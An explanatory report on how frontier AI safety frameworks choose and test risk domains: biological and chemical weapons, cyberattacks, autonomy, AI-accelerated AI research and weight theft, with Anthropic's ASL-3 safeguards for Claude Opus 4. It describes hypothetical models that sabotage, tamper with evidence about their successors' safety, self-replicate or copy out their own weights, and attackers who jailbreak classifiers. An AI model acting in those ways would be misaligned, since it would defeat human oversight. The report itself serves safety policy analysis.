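# Risk domains in frontier AI safety frameworks: biological and cyber misuse, autonomy, AI-accelerated AI research and model-weight theft

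## What frontier safety frameworks are and the dangers they list

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names the most serious dangers its most advanced models might pose and sets out the protections it will apply as those models grow more capable. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Three matter most here: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets the thresholds for the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting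 its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Developers reserve frontier safety frameworks for extreme harms and address most other harms from AI in separate policies. OpenAI sets the threshold at death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic refers to existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. Five concerns recur in the frameworks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models acting outside human control, AI that speeds up AI research, and theft of the models.

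The list is short partly because the criteria are strict. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can trace a causal path from the model to severe harm and can test for the abilities involved. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with older tools. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes damage that builds up slowly enough for society to respond.

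### From threat model to decision

Under a frontier safety framework, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place before releasing it or, in some cases, before training it further.

A frontier safety framework starts with a threat model, which describes how someone could use an AI model's capability, step by step, to cause severe harm. For a biological weapon, the actor might be a small group with a little laboratory training. OpenAI divides such a group's work into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Writing out these steps shows where the group would get stuck without help, and so which of the AI model's abilities would matter.

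The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it calls for stronger protection. Google identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need for the path to harm to work, and calls them a Critical Capability Level (CCL). In April 2026 it added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI also has two tiers, High and Critical. A model at High makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and needs safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI's written rule is to halt further development where it has not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

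Developers then test whether a model has reached a threshold. They can't test a bioweapons threshold directly, because that would require someone to build the weapon, so they use proxies such as questions about how to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. OpenAI runs automated tests with warning levels set in advance, and can follow them with "deep dives", which include expert probing and laboratory studies. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and has the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what people will eventually get the model to do. Google addresses the same concern with "alert thresholds", which it designs to signal that a model might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment.

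A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model. Security controls protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up. Deployment safeguards govern what people can do with the model once it is in use, and what the model can do on its own. A developer can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for misuse and cutting off accounts, or limiting access to people it has reason to trust. A model may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. The developer can guard against this by limiting the model's permissions and having people and other AI systems check what it does.

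A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is acceptably safe in a given use. The idea comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Google asks for a safety case whenever a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

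In the last step, the developer decides how to proceed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends release, more testing or a change of plan. Executives can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

Companies differ in how firmly they commit to the "then" in their if-then commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic separated the protections it plans to apply itself from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and it now says of the industry-wide set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research center, favored candor over promises that a company would not keep. It also worried that other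 developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Uplift and its baseline

Most thresholds for misuse depend on uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with the model than with a stated baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model meets the threshold.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example of a baseline, for its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons, is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

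A fixed date matters because it shows how small increases add up. In an invented example, a novice starts with a 1 percent chance of completing some dangerous procedure, and each new model adds two percentage points, so after ten models the chance is 21 percent. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor would have reported ten small increases and never crossed a threshold. Comparing each model with 2021 would have shown the full 20-point increase.

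The moving baseline also affects the release decision, though. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can already do and how well their makers protect them. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. This makes some sense, because withholding help that anyone can get elsewhere protects few people. But it means a model can be well past a threshold and still be released with weaker safeguards than the threshold originally required. Anthropic addresses this by promising that its risk reports will acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where its own models add little to it.

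### Why developers "cannot rule out" a threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Announcements like this have become common because many test results neither rule out a danger nor demonstrate it. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers prompted it poorly. The tests are also only proxies, so even full marks on questions about laboratory work do not prove that a novice could finish a weapon with the model's help.

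The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect that month let the company deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards were in place. A model in that band failed the first condition, so it had to meet the second. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safe before deploying it without the stronger safeguards. It chose this approach because needless safeguards block some legitimate questions and use some extra computing power, while missing ones could contribute to an irreversible attack. Anthropic also wanted to refine the protections before it depended on them.

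OpenAI's framework has no such two-way rule, but the company acted in much the same way in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened isolation, monitoring and protection of the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It reported a firm finding more than three weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Google has gone further by writing "cannot rule out" into a definition. A model reaches Google's TCL for stealth and situational awareness when, without extra protections, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

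The phrase says little about a model because it can apply both to one that is probably dangerous and to one whose testers have run out of hard questions. A confident "no" is not always much more informative. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that the judgment was "more subjective than we would like" and still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

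### One invented model, from test to release

Heron is an imaginary model whose developer follows rules like OpenAI's. In the developer's threat model, a novice wants to make a known pathogen but keeps failing at the lab work. Staff have set their warning threshold at 70 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A version of Heron trained not to refuse requests scores 78 percent.

The score is only grounds for further inquiry, so the safety committee orders a trial in which sixty volunteers with basic biology training attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure. Half use Heron, and half use the search engines and textbooks of 2021. Twelve of the thirty with Heron succeed, compared with seven of the other thirty. With groups this small, the true effect could be zero or more than twice the measured effect. The committee cannot rule out High capability, so it treats Heron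 as High.

Engineers now train Heron to refuse dangerous requests in biology and add a classifier, a second model that reads prompts and answers and blocks the harmful ones. They also set up a vetting scheme for working biologists and require two people to approve any access to the weights. Within a week, hired attackers find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the restrictions. The engineers retrain the classifier, and a second round of attacks yields only fragments. The safeguards report covers all of this, including the fragments. The committee recommends releasing Heron with advanced biology reserved for vetted users, and the executives agree.

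If Heron had been compared with last year's model, it might have shown no uplift, and then none of the later steps would have happened. The refusals and the classifier would have given very little protection if the developer had planned to publish the weights, since anyone who has the weights can remove or bypass them. If the tests had indicated Critical capability, the committee would have had to decide whether development could continue, long before anyone discussed a release.

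### Five concerns of different kinds

Heron's story is about misuse, and the if-then logic fits misuse best. It fits the other concerns less neatly.

With **biological and chemical weapons**, a person does the harm and the model supplies skill the person lacks. Developers worry most about novices, because there are many more of them than experts. They also worry that defenses are hard to build. OpenAI warns that a novel agent as severe as the worst known ones could kill millions, "with few available societal safeguards".

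**Cyberattacks.** This danger also comes from people misusing the model, but many skilled attackers already exist, and a model mostly helps them attack faster and in greater volume. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Defenders can use the same ability to find the flaws first, and Google cites automated defense as a reason for not requiring costlier security at its cyber threshold.

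**Autonomy.** A model could cause harm through its own conduct, without a malicious user. Developers therefore have to assess both what the model can do and what it tends to do when nobody has told it to do harm. Anthropic describes AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. Such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage if someone had steered them toward that goal, on purpose or by accident. Anthropic expects the problem first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety, even if it is never released to the public.

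**AI-accelerated AI research** is an indirect danger because it could bring every other ability on the list sooner than the protections against it. Anthropic writes that this alone could make all the other threats "develop very quickly". Google reasons that it can use its own rate of progress as evidence alongside the usual tests, because no outsider is likely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research with its models.

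**Theft of model weights.** Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals, so each of the other dangers can then occur without safeguards. Because theft is not a model capability that can be measured, most developers treat it as a security duty and set no capability threshold for it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security separately from the dangers that the companies track, and finds it in eleven of the twelve documents. Google recommends a security level for each of its CCLs, on a scale from the research organization RAND, with the highest level for models that could fully automate AI research. It also notes that the same controls guard against a model that tries to copy itself out. A thief who took Heron's weights would not need jailbreaks, because a little retraining would restore the version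 that scored 78.

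## Where the list came from: the first frameworks of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Their lists of dangers overlapped heavily from the start. AI researchers had already written about every one of these dangers by the end of May 2023, and a single table covered most of them.

### The precursors of 2023

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) has a separate section on weapons. OpenAI's red teamers, who deliberately look for harmful uses of a model, noted that GPT-4 could critique an attacker's plan for acquiring a weapon. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a weapon, but that it might change what a would-be attacker could learn, compared with ordinary search tools. This comparison with search tools is an early form of the uplift baseline.

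Two months later Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Weapons acquisition, cyber-offense, self-proliferation, AI development, and persuasion and manipulation became risk domains, or parts of one, in the first frameworks. The other four were deception, political strategy, long-horizon planning and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it. Shevlane and colleagues called the list non-exhaustive and did not justify the entries individually. They said only that most of the capabilities help someone exert influence or threaten security, and that some would help a misaligned model escape oversight. They also called for strong security around dangerous models, against insiders, outside attackers and the models themselves.

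Some of the testing had already begun. ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR, had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could self-proliferate before their wider release. OpenAI and its red teamers had tested GPT-4 on cyber operations and on buying certain chemicals.

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others made voluntary commitments to the US government, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to test for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of giving models tools, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. The list did not include persuasion or AI-accelerated AI research. The companies made a separate commitment to protect model weights for a stated commercial reason, agreeing to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual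 property".

In its first public report, ARC Evals, later renamed METR, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) as an AI agent's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. It then used ARA as one of two worked examples in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the founding proposal for frameworks. The proposal set out the if-then logic that frameworks still use, and asked developers to pause if a model became too capable for their protections.

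METR's other worked example was bioweapons. It cited biologists who had argued that language models might remove some of the barriers that held back earlier weapons programs, for instance by guiding a terrorist through laboratory protocols. For autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), METR imagined computer worms that spread by tricking people as well as by exploiting software, and that might be impractical to shut down if even a few humans helped them. Both examples required protecting a dangerous model's weights from theft, including, for ARA, theft by the model itself.

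METR described the two examples as illustrative. It mentioned cyberattacks only as something self-replicating systems might carry out. It also briefly mentioned automated AI research, as a capability that might call for an indefinite pause because the necessary protections were so far off.

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 listed three dangers in its definition of a powerful "dual-use" model. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reproduces the wording in its *Glossary*: making CBRN weapons easier for non-experts to build or obtain, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These too were examples, introduced by "such as". NTIA called the danger of models evading control "as-yet speculative". President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

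### The first lists and the reasons for them

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | CBRN, starting with biology | CBRN | Biosecurity only |
| Cyberattacks | An example of misuse | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Autonomy | Autonomy and replication | Model autonomy | Autonomy |
| AI research | A guess about a later level | Part of model autonomy | Machine learning R&D |
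| Persuasion | Absent | Persuasion | Absent |
| Theft of weights | A security duty | A security duty | A security duty |

Anthropic published its framework a week before METR's proposal, but credited the design to ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano. It named two sources of catastrophe. People might misuse a model, for example to create CBRN or cyber threats, or a model might spread and act against its designers' intentions even if nobody misused it.

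Anthropic said it had picked the dangers it thought "most likely to arise first" and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. It gave no analysis to show why these dangers were likely to come first. It also did not say why its work on misuse would begin with biology and leave cyber for later, although it had recently tested its models for biological risks. It left misinformation and bias to its other safety work, and said that harm AI causes indirectly, through broad social processes, was outside the policy's scope.

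For autonomy, Anthropic proposed a set of tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours. A model would pass a task by succeeding once in ten tries, and reach the threshold by passing half of the tasks. Sample tasks included writing a worm that spreads to undefended machines and retraining an open model to insult anyone who asks about its birthday. Anthropic regarded the tasks as simpler precursors to surviving and replicating in the real world.

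AI research appeared only in Anthropic's "early guess" at ASL-4, the level above ASL-3. Anthropic worried that stolen weights from such a model could give a malicious AI program a massive boost. By October 2024, according to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic had made AI research a formal threshold alongside CBRN weapons and was still assessing cyber.

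**OpenAI** announced its categories in October 2023, before it had written its framework. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* listed individualized persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats and "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term from ARC Evals. Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's new team for this work, called the last category "model autonomy" when he described the work to the US Senate. The December framework also used this broader name and included AI research under it.

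OpenAI (2023) gave a reason for every threshold, but its reasons for the categories were mostly organizational. Separate categories let it tune a model for each danger before testing, hire specialists and tailor the safeguards. It also described the list as the minimal set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophe it "could reasonably envision", and admitted the list was almost certainly incomplete. It did not publish these catastrophe scenarios, so outsiders could not check whether the four tripwires covered them.

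The thresholds come closer to explaining why each danger was on the list. Cyberattacks take scarce skills that people generally learn from experience, and a model could replace skilled professionals or speed up their work. Biological and chemical weapons depend less on materials than nuclear and radiological ones, so knowledge is more of an obstacle. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, and a model could make it almost free. OpenAI has since removed persuasion from the framework. A model that could replicate and survive on its own would be very difficult to control. One that could do AI research unaided might set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems.

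**Google DeepMind** was the first of the three to give AI research its own domain. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the framework on May 17. The framework based its choice of domains on "preliminary analyses", which it did not set out. Google wrote that its initial research indicated that powerful future models "seem most likely to pose risks in these domains".

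Google's framework, like OpenAI's, attached its detailed reasons to the thresholds. Many biological agents are out of amateurs' reach because amateurs don't know how to obtain or use them. Automating simple cyberattacks would make them cheaper and allow far more of them. Faster AI research could put advanced systems in the hands of malicious actors, who might then gain all the other capabilities on the list. Google also treated autonomy as a misuse problem, in which people direct a model that can rent hardware and run copies of itself. It deferred the risk of models acting against humans on their own initiative to future versions, although Anthropic had included that possibility eight months earlier.

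Google gave no reason for leaving out persuasion. This is odd, because a year earlier Shevlane and colleagues had reported that Google DeepMind was building tests of manipulation, including a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. It is easier to understand why Google left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, since it said it already tested for them and might add them later.

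### What the Seoul commitments required

Four days after Google's announcement, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included the three companies that already had frameworks, as well as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

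The signatories agreed to assess their models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how they had chosen them, and give specific examples of situations that would exceed them. They would say in advance how they would keep risks below the thresholds and what they would do if a model exceeded them. If no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They also made promises about internal accountability and openness with governments and the public.

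The commitments named no risk domains, such as biology, cyberattacks, autonomy or AI research, and left companies free to decide which severe risks to cover. Of the five recurring concerns, only weight security appears in the text. The signatories accepted it as a best practice, in almost the same words as the White House commitments. Companies were to take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

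Governments were more specific about their own plans. At the end of the same summit, 27 nations and the EU agreed to work toward shared thresholds. Their examples of severe risk included AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

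So the later signatories had a deadline but no list of risks. By November 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still the only signatories with detailed policies. That month's version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* presented excerpts from the three policies as ways to add detail to the Seoul commitments. It grouped the risks they covered under biological weapons, cyberoffense, automated AI research and autonomous replication, which gave companies without a policy a convenient template.

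### Independent analysis or a small circle

The three companies' agreement would be good evidence that the list is right if each had analyzed the threats independently. If they borrowed from one another, it is much weaker evidence, because they would have copied any mistake in the original too.

Weapons and cyberattacks are the risks that companies are most likely to have put on their lists independently. Governments worried about both long before language models existed, and any company that asked how its product might kill thousands of people would probably think of them on its own. OpenAI's red teamers were looking at weapons risks by March 2023, before anyone had published a framework.

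Self-replication is much harder to explain this way. Software companies don't usually test for it, and at all three companies its inclusion can be traced to ARC Evals. The group had public partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. It helped Anthropic design its autonomy tests, and OpenAI first listed the danger under the group's term. Google thanked the group, by then renamed METR, for its expertise on this kind of policy.

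Even Anthropic's and OpenAI's test tasks look related. One of Anthropic's sample tasks asked a model to build a copycat of Anthropic's API that would secretly collect customers' access keys. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a task of "simple software engineering in service of fraud", which meant building a proxy for OpenAI's API. OpenAI also used machine-learning tasks supplied by METR. GPT-4o failed all 100 trials of the replication tasks and all ten of METR's, so models were still far from being able to do what both companies were concerned about.

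Several people also worked on more than one of these documents. The paper by Shevlane and colleagues had authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and GovAI. Eight of its ten Google DeepMind authors appear in the credits of Google's framework. Christiano, another author, helped develop the policy design that Anthropic adopted and sat on the expert panel that commented on the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), another influential proposal, had six lead authors, three of whom had also worked on the Shevlane paper.

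OpenAI acknowledged other organizations' Responsible Scaling Policies, and Google cited METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government in the first footnote of its framework. Some of the numbers also match. Shevlane and colleagues gave "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage as one mark of an extreme risk. Anthropic used the same figure four months later, and it is still in OpenAI's framework.

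A contest that OpenAI opened in October 2023 suggests that persuasion looked like an obvious candidate to people who had not helped to write the frameworks. OpenAI offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best ideas about catastrophic misuse and received hundreds of entries. Roughly 70 percent of the entrants stressed persuasion, which Anthropic and Google both left off their first lists. The winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis, interfering with patients' medication and disrupting flights by radio. The contest is weak evidence about the rest of the list, because OpenAI had asked for "less obvious" dangers and rewarded unusual ones. Entrants had little reason to submit bioweapons, and a contest about misuse would naturally draw few entries about models acting on their own.

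The companies also shared a method, looking for dangers that a developer could detect by testing a model, which would have made their lists similar even without direct copying. Shevlane and colleagues excluded "structural" risks, which depend on how AI interacts with society and the economy, because testing a model reveals less about them. Anthropic made testability one of its two criteria. Dangers like mass unemployment or the slow concentration of power would therefore have been unlikely to appear on any of these lists, however serious.

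Borrowing therefore looks like the better explanation for the frameworks' structure and their less obvious entries, especially self-replication. AI research was probably borrowed too, since it appeared in the Shevlane table and METR's proposal before any company adopted it. The companies' reasons for including it ranged from Anthropic's concern about theft to OpenAI's concern about an intelligence explosion, as one might expect if they had adopted the category first and worked out its purpose later. Weapons and cyberattacks would probably have been included even without borrowing.

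GovAI reports that many of the companies that came later modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so the twelve frameworks that existed by the end of 2025 represent far fewer than twelve separate judgments about which dangers matter most.

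## Biological and chemical weapons: Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4 and its successors

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under its ASL-3 protections, which it applied because of biological risk. In May 2025 the company could not show that the model fell safely short of its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI took a similar step two months later. By late 2026 Anthropic was treating its best models as past that threshold, and the difficult judgments were about a higher threshold. However, in the largest public laboratory trial of whether AI gives novices this kind of help, those who could use AI models, including Opus 4, were no more likely to finish the main tasks than those who had only the internet.

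### Why biology came first

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for concentrating on biology. The first is the scale of the possible harm, since a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects. The second is that materials are becoming easier to get. Custom DNA has become cheaper, suppliers sell standardized kits, and basic laboratory equipment is easy to buy. Expertise is therefore the main thing many would-be attackers lack, and a language model can supply some of it. Unlike a website, a model can also respond when a beginner's procedure goes wrong.

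Defense is also slow, since a new vaccine takes months at best to develop, test and distribute. In the policy that applied when it released Opus 4, Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". Software is easier to defend because a company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight.

Specialists disagree about whether the scarce expertise is knowledge that people can write down or tacit knowledge, the practical skill they usually pick up at the bench, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done biological lab work, starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. Most of the experts Anthropic surveyed agreed that tacit knowledge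 matters, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. If skill is the main barrier, a novice could still be unable to do the work with help from a model that answers every written question correctly.

Chemical weapons fall under the same thresholds as biological weapons but get less attention. OpenAI expects that biological weapons could be more severe, so it prioritizes biology tests and uses the results as indicators for both. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on Opus 4 and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes.

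### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish between helping a novice make a known weapon and helping experts make a new one. Help for novices increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, while help for experts could lead to a weapon nobody has prepared for.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model can stand in for the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon |
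| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can make a regulated or novel biological agent without human intervention when connected to equipment |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | Tracked Capability Level (TCL): significant harm that falls short of severe | Critical Capability Level (CCL): severe harm |

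Anthropic now calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Google separates its tiers by how severe the harm would be, so they don't match Anthropic's. A model that helped a novice carry out a mass-casualty attack with a known pathogen could meet Google's higher threshold but only the lower one at Anthropic and OpenAI.

In May 2025, Anthropic defined the higher threshold by the help a model could give to "moderately resourced state programs". The threshold now concerns help to a team with, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model's help, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

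The companies' responses to these thresholds differ even more than the definitions. Under its own rules, OpenAI must halt development at Critical until it has worked out safeguards. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats.

### Why some lists dropped nuclear and radiological weapons

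OpenAI's first framework covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It argued that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material and specialized equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. These are good reasons to treat nuclear weapons differently, since a chatbot doesn't make fissile material easier to get. They apply much less well to radiological weapons, which can spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI said little about radiological weapons except that nuclear weapons would probably be much worse and should take priority.

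Anthropic's May 2025 policy named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its July 2026 thresholds, Anthropic lists only chemical and biological weapons and does not explain the change. One likely reason is that it could not do the nuclear testing itself. The US National Nuclear Security Administration had assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024. According to Anthropic, the agency shared only high-level results and guidance, to protect secrets. Anthropic addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, in separate compliance documents.

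Google instead broadened its domain, from biosecurity alone in its 2024 framework to CBRN as a single domain in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The practical difference may be smaller than it appears from the labels, because the report's part on jailbreak resistance has a section on chemical and biological harm but none on nuclear or radiological harm.

### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

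Anthropic published its evidence in the model's system card, the technical report released with it. The company distinguished between tests that can rule a danger out and tests that can rule it in, and concentrated on the first kind. A low enough score on a rule-out test indicates that the model lacks the ability. Ruling a danger in means showing that the model reliably gives dangerous help, which usually takes an expensive trial with people.

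Anthropic ran one trial with people, in which groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group scored 25 percent on average. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42 percent, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 times for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every participant still made critical errors.

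Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out significant added risk. The small groups justify some caution. Anthropic gave the control group's score as 25 percent, with a margin of 13 percentage points. If the true score was 12 percent, the uplift was more than 5 times, and if it was 38 percent, the uplift was about 1.7 times. The trial also had little chance of showing an uplift of 5 times, because even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times the control group's 25 percent.

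The other results were mixed:

- **Expert questioning.** Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model over three days. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, and also errors that would have stopped many attackers.
- **Long virology tasks.** Anthropic treated scores below 50 percent as ruling out the danger and scores above 80 percent as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task, in the best of five attempts, and 72 percent on the other.
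- **Bioweapons knowledge.** Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions. Anthropic's threshold was 27, and two earlier Claude models had managed 18.
- **Virology questions with images.** This test could no longer rule anything out, because Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the experts' average.

Other written tests have the same problem as the image-based test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models quickly reached near-perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests, well above those of human experts.

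Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers told the company Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Together with the uplift trial, this is enough to support "cannot rule out", but it falls far short of showing that a novice with Opus 4 could make a weapon. Anthropic had still published more evidence than most companies. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and credited only Anthropic with an uplift trial of this kind.

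### The protections and what they assume

Anthropic designed the new protections to stop a patient novice. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. This would require a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field, rather than a single successful trick.

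The main defense is a set of classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful information in real time. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless requests. Although the threshold covered all CBRN weapons, Anthropic at first aimed the classifiers only at biological ones. Slower and more accurate classifiers check conversations afterward. Organizations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption, which Anthropic grants after checking their identity and security.

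Anthropic also offered rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks and hired contractors to look for them on public forums and black markets. It expected it could strengthen the classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks. ASL-3 also included tighter security for the model's weights.

The best evidence that the classifiers work came from a public challenge in which people tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. But Anthropic ran the challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers. The ones it deployed were smaller and set to block fewer legitimate requests, so Anthropic warned that they might be easier to get past.

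The assumption about patience is also questionable. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out without further help. It thought a long series of consultations was more likely, but said its protection was weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. Its uplift trial gives some reason to worry about quick use, because participants had at most two days with Opus 4 and still scored more than twice as high as the control group.

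Anthropic's policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. The company took this to mean placing significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, and acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly. The looser reading is defensible, since no classifier stops everything, but it makes Anthropic's claim to have met the standard depend heavily on whether the company correctly identified the most likely routes.

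### From "cannot rule out" to a second threshold

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could give a novice enough help to meet the High threshold.

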